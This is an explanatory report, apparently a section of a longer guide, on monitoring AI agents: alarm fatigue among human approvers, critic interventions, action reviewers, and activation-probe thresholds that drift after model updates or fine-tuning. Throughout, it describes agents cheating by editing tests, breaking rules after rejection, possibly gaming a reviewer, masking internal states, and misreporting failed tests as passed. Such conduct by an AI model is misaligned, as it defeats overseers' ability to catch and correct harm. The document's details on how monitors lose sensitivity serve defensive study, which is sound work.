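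### Alarm fatigue

When an alarm alerts a person, how well they respond depends on how many alarms they see. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed studies of software that warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions. Doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of the warnings. Many of those overrides were reasonable because the warnings didn't matter for the patient, but doctors who get used to dismissing warnings can also dismiss the ones that do matter.

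Doctors seem to heed warnings more often when the warnings are sorted by severity. *Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two American hospitals that used the same list of drug interactions. One hospital presented every warning in the same way, and its doctors accepted 34% of the most severe ones. The other reserved its strongest form of warning for the most severe interactions, and its doctors accepted all of these warnings, mainly because the software blocked the order. Doctors there also accepted 29% of moderately severe warnings, which they could still dismiss, compared with 10% at the first hospital. The hospitals may have differed in other ways, but the result supports matching the response to the risk.

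Coding agents have produced a similar problem. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes users who stop paying close attention after approving many commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this figure alone doesn't prove carelessness.

In a test with paid participants, Anthropic replaced one routine request in each coding session with a dangerous command. Only 143 of 1,053 participants (13.6%) blocked it, hyrax.dev reports, while Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Participants blocked about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% once they had seen 50 or more prompts, but the classifier's rate didn't fall.

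These participants had no alarm pointing them to a suspicious command, so reviewers of flagged runs should do better. But if a reviewer catches only 13.6% of harmful runs, the net benefit of calling a reviewer in the earlier example falls from 10,000 dollars to about 1,360, and the probability needed to justify the call rises from 0.5% to about 3.5%.

The second reader also leaves human reviewers far fewer false alarms. At five minutes each, the probe's 10,000 daily alarms would take more than 800 hours to review, and a reviewer who handled 100 a day would see a true one about every 12 days. The second stage leaves 57 alarms a day. One person could review them in under five hours, and about one in eight would be true. Operators can also copy Anthropic's test by slipping known harmful runs into the queue to measure how many the reviewers catch.

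Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its permission prompts. Plans may be wrong more often than commands are dangerous. People may also read more carefully when they are asked for one substantial decision instead of dozens of small ones. If so, an alarm should present the whole run with an explanation, and do so rarely.

### When accurate warnings make things worse

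Even a response that nobody ignores can do more harm than good. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, called a critic, to predict from an agent's steps so far whether the agent would fail its task. The critic predicted failure very well on new tasks, with an AUROC of 0.94.

They then let the critic intervene whenever it estimated the chance of failure at above 60%. In some runs the system undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again. In others it left the action in place and added a warning that the agent would probably fail. The table shows how often three agents succeeded without the critic and with the best of the four versions tested, on research questions (HotPotQA) and simulated household tasks (ALFWorld).

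| Agent | HotPotQA alone | HotPotQA with critic | ALFWorld alone | ALFWorld with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | 5.8% | 8.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 14.7% | 15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% | 16.1% | 16.6% |

The critic never helped on the research questions, and it lowered MiniMax's performance by more than 25 percentage points. It helped a little on the household tasks, where the agents nearly always failed anyway.

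To explain the difference, let $p$ be the agent's failure rate without intervention, $r$ the share of failing runs that the intervention rescues, and $d$ the share of successful runs that it ruins. The success rate changes by

$$pr - (1-p)d$$

so intervention helps only if $p > d/(r+d)$. This resembles the earlier rule for acting, with the damage to good runs as the cost and the rescue of bad ones as the benefit. In a pilot with Qwen on 50 household tasks, $r$ was about 12% and $d$ about 56%, which gives a threshold of 82%. Qwen failed 89% of the time, so the formula correctly predicted a gain.

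Most of the damage came from the interruption itself. With Qwen on the research questions, intervening at random as often as the critic did gave a success rate of 49%, close to the critic's 51%. In nearly all the ruined runs, an intervention came in the first two steps, when the agent was about to succeed. Even with perfect prediction, intervening only in runs that would otherwise fail would have added just 4 to 8 points, while letting the agent finish twice and choosing the better result could have added 7 to 11.

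These experiments concern failed tasks. An operator would gladly lose many tasks to prevent one serious harm, but the ruined runs still matter. If an interruption ruins one harmless run in ten, acting on every probe alarm in the running example would ruin about 1,000 runs a day to interrupt 8 harmful ones. Acting only on alarms that the second reader confirms would ruin about 5 to interrupt 7. Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks, run with and without the intervention. When harm is rare, such a pilot can measure how much ordinary work the intervention spoils, but measuring how much harm it prevents requires staged harmful runs.

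Responding to a desperation alarm requires extra caution because a badly worded message could strengthen the state that set it off. Telling the agent that it is about to fail is a kind of rejection, and in Jhaveri and colleagues' experiment, rejection increased both Gemma's frustration and its rule-breaking. Nobody has tested whether responses to an alarm have this effect, although that would only require comparing probe scores before and after different messages.

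### Choosing between responses

Reviewing a run afterwards doesn't disrupt it, but the review may come too late to prevent harm. OpenAI's monitor for Astra reads the model's reasoning and actions while the agent keeps working. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* warns developers that an action may already be complete when the monitor raises a concern, and that stopping the conversation doesn't undo it. Later review suits reversible harm, such as an edited test file, and it also supplies confirmed cases for improving the monitor.

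Pausing disrupts work more, especially when the work is hard to resume. In ChatGPT and Codex, users can often read what the monitor found and allow the task to continue, according to OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* A developer using OpenAI's programming interface can't resume a stopped conversation. A false alarm is more disruptive there, so a stop should require stronger evidence.

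Holding a single action while another model checks it is a narrower form of pause. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI does this when Codex tries to act outside its sandbox, the restricted area where it can work freely. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 720 needed review and the reviewer denied 7. The agent found a safer way to continue after 4 of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other 3. Manual approval would have interrupted someone for all 720.

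The reviewer gives its reasons when it denies an action, which may explain why agents recover from its denials more often than from the critic's interventions. The reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped. The system ends the run after several denials in a row, since an agent that keeps being refused might try to game the reviewer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra never tried to get around a denial in a test designed to check for this. Trębacz and colleagues caution that the reviewer doesn't protect against a model that hides its intentions, because the request may look harmless.

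This response seems the best match for an affect-like signal. Rising task badness in Qwen doesn't show which action will be the cheat, but a developer could respond by sending more of the agent's actions to the reviewer for the next few turns, including some that would normally run unchecked. A false alarm would then lead to a few extra checks and a short delay. No published system works this way yet.

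An alarm could also trigger a prompt asking the agent to report its difficulty instead of continuing. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) found that some OpenAI models cheated much less when they could hand a faulty task to a person. The models had that option from the start, so the result doesn't show what happens if a monitor offers it only once the agent is struggling. Every agent could be given the option from the start without a monitor, so a prompt triggered by an alarm is worth adding only if it reduces cheating further. The prompt should invite a report without telling the agent that it has failed again.

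Changing an impossible task does the most to remove the cause. If two software tests contradict each other, correcting them lets the agent finish honestly, and Qwen's task badness stayed low on the solvable version of its task. But researchers measured that in separate runs and haven't shown that correcting a task midway lowers the score or prevents a cheat. The score also doesn't distinguish impossible tasks from hard ones, so someone has to examine the task first, which takes an amount of effort closer to calling a person than to a second reading. The correction can still be worth the effort where many runs share the same task, because one faulty test may be setting off hundreds of alarms. Steering the model toward calm would avoid that work, but it has side effects, described in a later section.

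## Keeping the monitor valid as models and use change

An unchanged threshold that passed its test can stop working because developers update models, users bring new tasks, and harm becomes more or less common. Acting on an alarm can also prevent the harm that would have confirmed the alarm was correct. The table shows how each change affects the monitor's accuracy.

| Change | Ranking (AUROC) | False-positive rate | Precision | Calibration |
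|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer updates the model | Often holds, but can fall after fine-tuning | Can rise or fall many times over | Can move either way | Usually lost |
| Tasks or users change | Can rise or fall | Rises if more harmless runs resemble harmful ones | Usually falls when false alarms rise | Usually gets worse |
| Harm becomes more or less common | Unchanged | Unchanged | Moves almost in proportion while harm is rare | Predicted risks are all off by about the same factor |
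| Responses to alarms prevent harm | Looks worse than it is | Hardly changes | Looks lower than it is | Predicted risks look too high |

### Old thresholds on updated models

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested what happens when a developer updates a model but keeps the old probe and threshold. Their probes recognise harmful user requests and don't measure affect-like signals or predict what an agent will do, but the arithmetic of the threshold is the same.

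The researchers tested 16 public updates to models with up to 9 billion parameters. For each update, they trained a linear probe on the older model's activations, using 4,000 prompts, half of them harmful. They set the threshold so that 1% of a separate set of harmless prompts would raise an alarm. Then they ran the same test prompts through the old and new models and compared the error rates. They repeated two of these tests on a second dataset, for 18 comparisons in total.

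The false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 of the 18 comparisons and fell by more than 90% in another. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058. The table shows five of the updates.

| Update | False-positive rate multiplied by | Sensitivity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base model to chat model | 17 | 40% to 79% | 0.917 to 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base model to chat model | 6.8 | 41% to 68% | 0.920 to 0.921 |
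| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, base models | 3.2 | 42% to 57% | 0.916 to 0.916 |
| OLMo 2 7B, last stage of chat training | 1.1 | 83% to 84% | 0.986 to 0.986 |
| Mistral 7B chat model, version 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.06 | 74% to 37% | 0.978 to 0.973 |

In the first row, the average false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The multiplier of 17 is slightly higher than these figures imply because it averages the ratios from many random splits of the data.) In the running example, that would raise the number of false alarms from about 10,000 to about 151,000 a day. The probe also caught more harmful prompts, but its likelihood ratio fell from about 39 to 5.

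An operator would notice 151,000 alarms within the first day. The change in the last row is more dangerous because it makes alarms rarer. If the running example's monitor changed in the same way, false alarms would fall from 10,000 a day to about 550 and precision would rise roughly ninefold. The operator might mistake this for an improvement, even though the monitor would now miss more than six of the ten harmful runs, up from fewer than three.

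The false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of the first nine comparisons, which were mostly base models turned into chat models. Among the other nine, mostly updates to existing chat models, the rate at least doubled in two and had the large fall in one. Shire and Kim warn against concluding that updates to a finished chat model are safer, because the two groups also differed in how they formatted the prompts. Three updates in the second group changed both the weights and the text wrapped around the user's message. Developers would be wise to treat a new system prompt or chat template as an update too.

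### Why AUROC misses the shift

Suppose five harmless runs score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and three harmful runs score 5, 7 and 8. A threshold of 6.5 flags none of the harmless runs and two of the harmful ones. An update then adds 3 to every score. The harmless runs now score 4, 5, 6, 7 and 9, and the harmful ones 8, 10 and 11. The old threshold flags two of the five harmless runs and all three harmful ones.

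AUROC is 0.93 both before and after, because the harmful run scores higher in 14 of the 15 possible pairs of a harmful and a harmless run. Raising the threshold to 9.5 restores the original results exactly.

The same shift increases false alarms by a larger factor when the threshold is stricter. The next table shows the effect if harmless scores follow a normal distribution and an update raises all of them by one standard deviation.

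| False-positive rate before | After | Multiplied by | False alarms a day in the running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 26% | 5 | 50,000 to 260,000 |
| 1% | 9.2% | 9 | 10,000 to 92,000 |
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 18 | 1,000 to 18,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.33% | 33 | 100 to 3,300 |

Shire and Kim's data show the same tendency. With a threshold set for 5% instead of 1%, the false-positive rate at least doubled in only 5 of the 18 comparisons. They didn't test the much stricter thresholds that rare harm requires, where the problem is probably worse.

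Real updates also change how widely the scores spread. Shire and Kim modelled both effects by moving each old score $x$ to

$$\tilde{x} = \mu_1 + (x-\mu_0)\,\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_0}$$

where $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ are the average and standard deviation of harmless scores before the update, and $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ are the same quantities afterwards. Suppose harmless scores average 2 with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 4.33, which normally distributed scores would exceed 1% of the time. If an update raises the average to 2.5, the false-positive rate becomes 3.4%. If it also raises the standard deviation to 1.3, the rate becomes 8%.

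Across 63 combinations of update and layer in the second group, this model's predictions were within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change 90% of the time, compared with 73% for a model that allowed only a shift. Many of those combinations had barely changed, which made them easy to predict. Among the 22 that had changed substantially, the rates were 77% for this model and 41% for the shift-only model.

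Changes in the average and spread therefore explain most of the damage. Developers can measure both from harmless prompts alone.

### When fine-tuning damages the ranking

A new threshold can't help if harmful runs no longer score higher than harmless ones. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested for this by training probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then modifying the models in 12 ways. Some modifications used quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely so that it needs fewer computing resources to run. Others used LoRA, which reduces the computation needed for fine-tuning by training only a small set of added weights, or QLoRA, which does the same on a quantised model.

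| Modification | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% of tests | None |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43% | 14% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

The results also depended on what the probe detected. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of tests of a probe for personal information, but in 8% of tests of a probe that separated unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. The unsafe-request probe stayed fairly stable after fine-tuning for safer behaviour, so training a model on a behaviour doesn't necessarily break a monitor for it.

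Duan measured whether harmful examples still scored above harmless ones, while Shire and Kim measured how many harmless examples crossed a fixed threshold. By Duan's criteria, none of Shire and Kim's 18 comparisons would count as a failure, not even the one with a false-positive rate of 15.12%. Because Duan measured ranking, the reassuring result for quantisation doesn't show that an old threshold is safe on a quantised model.

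The studies also differ on how much fine-tuning harms the ranking. When Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral with LoRA, the median fall in AUROC was about 0.009, a quarter of Duan's figure. The two studies used different models, data and amounts of training, so the comparison doesn't show which of these explains the gap.

The kind of training also mattered in Shire and Kim's experiments. After 25 training steps on a safety dataset, the false-positive rate at the worst-affected layer was 21 times its target. After 25 steps on general instructions, the worst figure was 1.6 times. More training didn't make the damage worse. They interpret this as safety training moving harmless prompts toward the harmful end of the probe's scale. A developer therefore can't assume that a short round of safety training won't affect its monitors.

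Duan found that the lost information was usually still in the activations. Probes retrained on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Another repair keeps the old probe and needs no labels. It runs the same prompts through both versions of the model and learns a mapping from the new activations back to the old ones. With this mapping, the old probe recovered enough AUROC in all 111 cases that needed repair. But the mapping restores only the probe's ranking of inputs, so a developer who uses it still has to reset the threshold. When Shire and Kim tried two such mappings, one left the false-positive rate off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in every case, and the other did so in about half.

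### Emotion vectors after further training

Neither study tested an emotion vector, but emotion vectors are likely to have the same problem. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5's emotion vectors formed during its initial training on text, but that later training made some, such as "gloomy", more active and others, such as "exasperated", less active.

Suppose a developer had set a threshold on "gloomy" before that training to give a false-positive rate of 0.01%, and the training then raised harmless scores by half a standard deviation. If those scores were normally distributed, the rate would rise to about 0.06%. A threshold on "exasperated" would produce fewer alarms and more missed cases. Neither change would mean the model had become more or less likely to cause harm.

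The developer could rebuild the vector by running the original stories through the new model. This may improve the ranking, but the new vector can differ in length and direction, so its scores may not be comparable with the old ones, in which case the old threshold would no longer be valid.

Measuring the rise in a signal, as Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues did with task badness, should give some protection, because a uniform shift in scores cancels out. But a change in their spread still affects the rise. If scores spread out by 30%, a 3-point rise becomes 3.9 points, which could push harmless runs over the threshold.

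An update may also change how a model behaves. If it made the model reason less between attempts, as GPT-OSS does, the signal might stop rising before a cheat, and adjusting the threshold would not restore the warning.

### New tasks and changing rates of harm

The false-positive rate can change even if the model doesn't. Suppose a monitor flags 0.1% of easy harmless runs and 2% of harmless runs in which the agent struggles. If the agent struggles in 5% of runs, the overall rate is about 0.2%. If customers start bringing harder work and that share rises to 20%, the overall rate becomes 0.48%, and false alarms in the running example increase from about 2,000 a day to 4,800.

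The monitor's ranking of runs can also get worse, because similar runs are harder to separate. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, cite a study that tested 104 models of heart disease risk on new patients. The median AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.64, and about a third of the fall came from the new patients being more alike. A monitor's AUROC could fall similarly on a service whose users all bring difficult tasks.

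A change in the base rate affects precision and calibration instead. If harmful runs in the running example fell from 10 a day to 2, precision would fall to about a fifth of its old value, and every predicted risk would be about five times too high.

Hospitals have seen this kind of calibration drift for years. Van Calster and colleagues describe models built on 2003 data to predict kidney injury in American veterans' hospitals. Over the next nine years, the share of patients with the injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2% and the models increasingly overestimated the risk, although their AUROC stayed at about 0.75.

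EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery, drifted further. In British and Irish data from 2001 to 2011, its average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, partly because patients were getting older. The actual death rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. The model overestimated deaths by a factor of 1.4 at the start and 2.7 at the end, but its AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline.

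AUROC can improve while a model's predictions get worse. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, a model that predicted which emergency patients would need a bed had an AUROC of 0.860 on its training data and averaged 0.875 over the next six years, but its average daily error in the number of beds rose from 0.04 to 7.42. Retraining every six months raised AUROC to 0.893, and retraining every three months did no better.

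When only the base rate has changed, the log-odds correction described earlier is enough. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* predicted coronary artery damage in Kawasaki disease, an inflammation of the blood vessels. The damage affected 2.4% of patients in one Chinese cohort and 9.7% in another, about a 4.4-fold difference in odds. The researchers therefore adjusted only the model's intercept, which has the same effect as the log-odds correction.

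With AI agents, it is hard to tell a change in how often harm occurs from a change in the monitor's sensitivity. If the running example's monitor has been catching 8 harmful runs a day and starts catching 4, harmful runs may have become half as common, or the monitor may have lost half its sensitivity, as the probe on the Mistral chat model did. Live alarms look much the same in both cases. The developer can tell them apart by staging a known number of harmful runs and checking how many the monitor catches.

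### When a response prevents the harm

Stopping flagged runs can make a monitor look less accurate than it is. Suppose the running example's monitor flags 8 of the 10 harmful runs and the operator stops 6 of those 8 before any damage. The day's records then show only four harmful runs, two flagged and two missed. Calculated from those records, the monitor's sensitivity would be 50% instead of 80%, and its precision would be 0.02% instead of 0.08%.

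In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) call this becoming a victim of one's own success. Their example is a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond with fluids and steroids, the blood pressure stays up, and the warning is recorded as a false alarm. Hospitals may then abandon a model that was helping.

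Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, estimated the size of the error by simulation. When alerts raised the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points, a model's measured sensitivity was about 40% below its true value and its measured precision about 65% below, even though the model had not changed.

Results for unflagged patients stay accurate, provided that alerts are the only way the model affects treatment. This gives a correction:

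$$\text{sensitivity} = 1 - \frac{\text{harmful cases with no alarm}}{\text{harmful cases there would have been without the monitor}}$$

In the running example this is 1 − 2/10, or 80%. The difficulty is finding the 10, because the operator saw only four.

One way to check whether alarms are correct is to withhold the response to a random sample of them, but hospitals object on ethical grounds to ignoring warnings about real patients. Developers can avoid this problem by restarting a copy of the flagged run in a sandbox. Some responses also leave evidence. If a reviewer blocks a command that would have deleted a database, the log still contains the command, and the developer can count the alarm as correct. Correcting a faulty task may leave no such record, because the agent might never attempt the harmful action.

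Acting on a prediction can also make it come true. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that gives certain patients with lung failure a 9% chance of survival. Doctors therefore deny these patients a machine that oxygenates the blood, more of them die, and the retrained model puts their chances at zero. Similarly, if an operator of AI agents stopped every flagged run and recorded it as harmful without checking, retraining the monitor on those records would reinforce its false alarms.

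Even steady calibration can be a bad sign. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* proves that a model that is well calibrated both before and after people start acting on its predictions is useless for decisions, because acting on them has not changed outcomes. If an operator's responses prevent harm, the original risk estimates should start to look too high.

### A maintenance routine

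Before releasing an update, the developer runs saved transcripts of harmless runs through the new model and counts how many score above the old threshold. This requires the transcripts themselves, since the old scores don't measure the new model. In Shire and Kim's tests at different layers, this kind of count flagged 94% of the cases in which the false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved, and passed 89% of the others. A check based on AUROC flagged 2% of the cases with such a change.

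Checking a strict threshold requires a large store of harmless runs. If the threshold is set for a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, about 3 of 30,000 harmless runs should exceed it. Nine or more would be strong evidence that the rate had risen, but a 50% rise could easily go undetected.

The store should include plenty of honest failures, counted separately. When Microsoft's Phi-3-mini became Phi-3.5-mini, the probe's false-positive rate rose by only 17% on ordinary prompts, but it became 2.2 times as high on safe prompts that sound dangerous. For a desperation monitor, a similar increase among struggling agents could go unnoticed in the average false-positive rate.

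Running the new model on saved transcripts shows how its activations differ from the old model's, but not how its behaviour differs, because the old model wrote the words. The developer should therefore also have the new model attempt a sample of the same tasks from the beginning. Old transcripts also don't reflect changes in what users ask for, so the developer should regularly add recent runs to the store, even when the model stays the same.

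The developer resets the threshold using the new scores and the same procedure as the first time. In Shire and Kim's first nine comparisons, resetting it on 1,000 stored prompts brought the average false-positive rate to within 2% of its target.

Skipping the store and choosing whatever threshold keeps the number of live alarms constant would be a mistake if harm became more common. Suppose the running example's service allows 100 alarms a day and harmful runs rise from 10 to 1,000. Staying at 100 alarms would mean raising the threshold until at least 900 of the harmful runs triggered no alarm.

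The store also needs protection from contamination by harmful prompts. A threshold set to flag 1% of 1,000 prompts is near the tenth-highest score, so ten high-scoring harmful prompts are enough to raise it above the scores of all the harmless ones. When Shire and Kim added ten such prompts, the monitor caught less than 2% of harmful prompts.

**Retesting on known harmful runs shows whether the monitor still catches them.** A reset restores the false-positive rate but may not restore sensitivity. The probe caught 40% of harmful prompts on Mistral's base model and, after a reset, 35% on its chat model. A small test would detect a fall as large as the one between the two Mistral chat models, since a monitor that used to catch about 15 of 20 staged harmful runs would catch about 7.

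The developer should report the results for each kind of harm separately, because a monitor can stop detecting one kind while its overall figures hold steady. A new model will no longer misbehave in some of the staged scenarios, so the developer will have to write harder ones. If sensitivity has fallen, the developer can rebuild the vector or retrain the probe, and must then set the threshold again.

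**Reviewing a random sample of unflagged runs** is the only step that can find harm nobody thought to stage. It can't measure harm as rare as 10 runs in a million, but it can catch a new problem that has become fairly common. If an update made an agent misuse its permissions in 0.1% of unflagged runs, a random sample of 3,000 would have a 95% chance of including at least one case. Reviewers should draw a new sample after every update and at regular intervals, and add any harmful runs they find to the test set.

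## When training pushes against the signal

Ordinary model updates change a monitor's accuracy by accident. A developer can also weaken a monitor by training the model in response to what it finds. Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to become less accurate once people use it as a target. If a hospital rewards wards for recording fewer falls, patients may fall less often, or nurses may record fewer of the falls that happen. Similarly, if a model's desperation score drops after training, the training may have changed what leads to harm, or only the signal that the monitor detects.

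The most direct way to make the signal a training target is to reduce the model's reward whenever its "desperate" score is high. The reward improves equally whether the model handles failure better or failure just stops affecting the score.

Developers can also push against the signal without measuring any activations. If human raters prefer calm replies, training on their ratings removes distressed language. The activations behind that language may or may not change.

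Selection is easier to overlook because it involves no penalty. A developer might train several versions of a model and release the one with the fewest alarms, or delete flagged transcripts from the next model's training data. Suppose version A produces 100 harmful runs in a test and 80 of them raise alarms, while version B produces 150 and 60 of them raise alarms. A developer who picks the version with fewer alarms would release B, which produced more harmful runs.

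### Less harm but a weaker monitor

Training can ruin a monitor even if the model never hides anything. Suppose a model produces 100 harmful runs in a large test, and a desperation monitor flags 80 of them. The other 20 involve no distress, like the destructive actions that Claude Mythos Preview took while its positive emotion scores were high. The developer then trains the model to avoid the kind of harm the monitor found, which removes 95% of the harmful runs that the monitor would flag and none of the others.

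That leaves 4 harmful runs that raise alarms and 20 that don't. The number of harmful runs has fallen from 100 to 24, which is a large improvement, but the monitor's sensitivity has fallen from 80% to 17%. The table compares this result with two others that training could produce.

| Effect of training | Harmful runs | With an alarm | Without an alarm | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100 | 80 | 20 | 80% |
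| Removes 95% of the harm that raises alarms | 24 | 4 | 20 | 17% |
| Removes 76% of all harm | 24 | 19 | 5 | 80% |
| Removes 95% of the alarms but no harm | 100 | 4 | 96 | 4% |

A developer who only counts alarms can't distinguish the second row from the last, because both have 4 alarms. Someone who still believed the monitor caught 80% of them would estimate that 5 harmful runs remained, when the true number could be 24 or 100.

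The total number of harmful runs is also an incomplete guide. It is 24 in both the second and third rows, but four times as many harmful runs escape the monitor in the second. If the operator was already stopping every flagged run in time, the training in the second row prevents no further harm, because 20 harmful runs escape the monitor both before and after training. The operator just has to intervene less often. If the operator was stopping half of the flagged runs in time, the training reduces the number of runs that complete their harm from 60 to 22.

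In general, if training removes a share $a$ of the harm that raises alarms and a share $b$ of the harm that doesn't, a monitor with sensitivity $s$ ends up with

$$s' = \frac{s(1-a)}{s(1-a)+(1-s)(1-b)}$$

Sensitivity stays the same only if $a = b$. To check whether it has changed, the developer needs harmful runs found without the monitor.

The alarms also become less useful. In the running example, the same training would reduce harmful runs from 10 a day to 2.4, and true alarms from 8 to 0.4. The monitor would still raise about 10,000 false alarms, so its precision would fall from 0.08% to 0.004%. With the invented costs used earlier, the average alarm would no longer justify even a one-dollar reading by a second model. The training would still be worthwhile in most cases, but the developer should then rebuild the monitor or retire it, rather than continue to quote a sensitivity of 80%.

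### Training away the language of distress

When Anthropic proposed monitoring emotion vectors, it also warned developers against training models to suppress emotional expression. Such training may leave the underlying patterns in place and teach the model to mask them, which Anthropic calls "a form of learned deception" that could spread to other behaviour. Anthropic's post reports no experiment that tests this prediction. The closest evidence is that steering a model toward desperation increased cheating while its reasoning stayed composed. This shows that a model's language can fail to reflect its internal patterns, but steering caused the mismatch in this case, and training may not have the same effect.

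If training removed only the language expressing a state, text monitors would degrade first. An activation probe would become more valuable, because it could still detect the state when the transcript no longer showed it. If training also lowered the probe's score without changing the behaviour, neither monitor would give a warning.

Gemma's frustration seems easy to remove. Jhaveri and colleagues cite work by Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) in which a small amount of preference training, which teaches a model to favour some replies over others, stopped Gemma from becoming frustrated when users rejected its answers. Jhaveri and colleagues take this as a sign that the states models enter on their own are weaker than those produced by steering. Alternatively, brief training may change a model's tone more easily than the tendencies behind it. To decide between these explanations, researchers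 would have to measure both the activations and the rule-breaking after the training.

Anthropic would rather change the causes of desperation. It suggests teaching models not to associate failing software tests with desperation, and including more examples of resilience under pressure in the text that models first learn from. This could reduce cheating, but if failing tests no longer raised the "desperate" score, the monitor would give less warning of any cheating that remained. The developer would have to measure the monitor's sensitivity again even if the training had worked as intended.

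### Fine-tuning Gemma to be less frustrated

Jhaveri and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether such training changes behaviour. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 27B in five ways. Three used the model's own correct solutions to 6,000 school maths problems, narrated in a calm or neutral tone. Two of these also included 1,500 review exercises in which the model finds and fixes a planted error. The fourth trained the model to have a joyful character, and the fifth used synthetic documents that present failure more positively.

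A calmer model writes calmer replies, which it then reads as part of the conversation. To rule out this effect, the researchers gave every model the same conversations, in which the original Gemma had received seven rejections. The original model then broke a rule 65% of the time. The table shows how each fine-tuned model differed from it. The third column shows the change in how much more often a model breaks rules after rejections than after neutral replies. The last column shows the change in how often it repaired an error inserted into a maths solution.

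| Training | Desperation score (standard deviations) | Rule-breaking (points) | Extra rule-breaking after rejection (points) | Errors repaired (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm narration with review | −0.25 | −18.5 | No clear change | +3.3 to +5.5 |
| Neutral narration with review | −0.28 | −16.3 | No clear change | About the same |
| Calm narration without review | −0.15 | −11.7 | No clear change | −2.0 to −3.2 |
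| Joyful character | −0.37 | −29.2 | −12.5 | −5.2 |
| Documents about failure | −0.43 | −39.1 | −18.7 | −22.7 |

Every method lowered both the desperation score and the rate of rule-breaking, so the training did more than suppress the signal. The neutral narration worked about as well as the calm one, which suggests the model wasn't simply copying a soothing tone.

However, the lower desperation scores probably explain little of the improvement. In the same study, each standard deviation increase on the desperation probe raised the log-odds of misbehaviour by 0.27. A fall of 0.28 standard deviations would therefore reduce the rate from 65% to about 63%, but the model trained on neutral narration broke rules only 48% of the time. The first three methods also reduced rule-breaking about as much after neutral replies as after rejections, so they seem to have improved Gemma's behaviour in general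 without much changing its reaction to rejection.

Only the joyful character and the documents about failure clearly weakened that reaction, and both made the model worse at dealing with mistakes. The joyful model caught 24.5% of planted errors, compared with 40.5% for the original. The model trained on the documents marked 21% of correct solutions as needing repair, about twice the original's rate, and repaired far fewer of the real errors. Jhaveri and colleagues trained each model only once, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

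A developer who used one of these methods would still have to check the monitor, because scores and rule-breaking could both fall whether the probe worked as well as before or now missed most of the remaining rule-breaking. Jhaveri and colleagues advise against trying to eliminate these states, warning that such training may only suppress a state's expression and make it harder to detect. They would instead aim to keep the states within a harmless range.

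### When a failed test reads as a pass

The strongest warning about side effects comes from steering. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues subtracted the task badness direction at increasing strengths on a task where Qwen normally cheated in 97% of runs. In runs without cheating, they also counted how often the model's reply to a failed test pointed out that the tests contradicted each other.

| Dose, as a share of the activations' length | Runs with cheating | Replies that point out the contradiction |
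|---|---|---|
| 25% | 39% | 99% |
| 37.5% | 10% | 54% |
| 50% | 0% | 10% |

At the lowest of these doses, the model still understood its situation, so the steering had changed part of what leads to cheating. At higher doses, cheating kept falling, but the model also became worse at recognising failure, until it reported failed tests as passed. Such an agent believes it has already succeeded, so it doesn't edit the tests.

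Other checks could easily miss that the model misreads its own test results. At the highest dose, it still solved a version of the task with consistent tests in all 20 runs. That check couldn't reveal the misreading, because on a solvable task the belief that the tests have passed is eventually correct. Benchmark scores wouldn't suggest this problem either. They fell by 5.8 percentage points on school maths problems and by 3.7 on general knowledge and reasoning, but held steady on following instructions and on declining to answer unanswerable questions.

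Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues conclude that distress-like states and a model's assessment of its own progress are entangled. The Gemma results fit this conclusion because the two methods that weakened the reaction to rejection the most also damaged error repair the most. Steering and fine-tuning are different interventions, and the evidence for each comes from one model, but developers should test for the problem whenever they train a model to be less distressed. A simple test is to give the model clear evidence that its work has failed and check whether it reports the failure.

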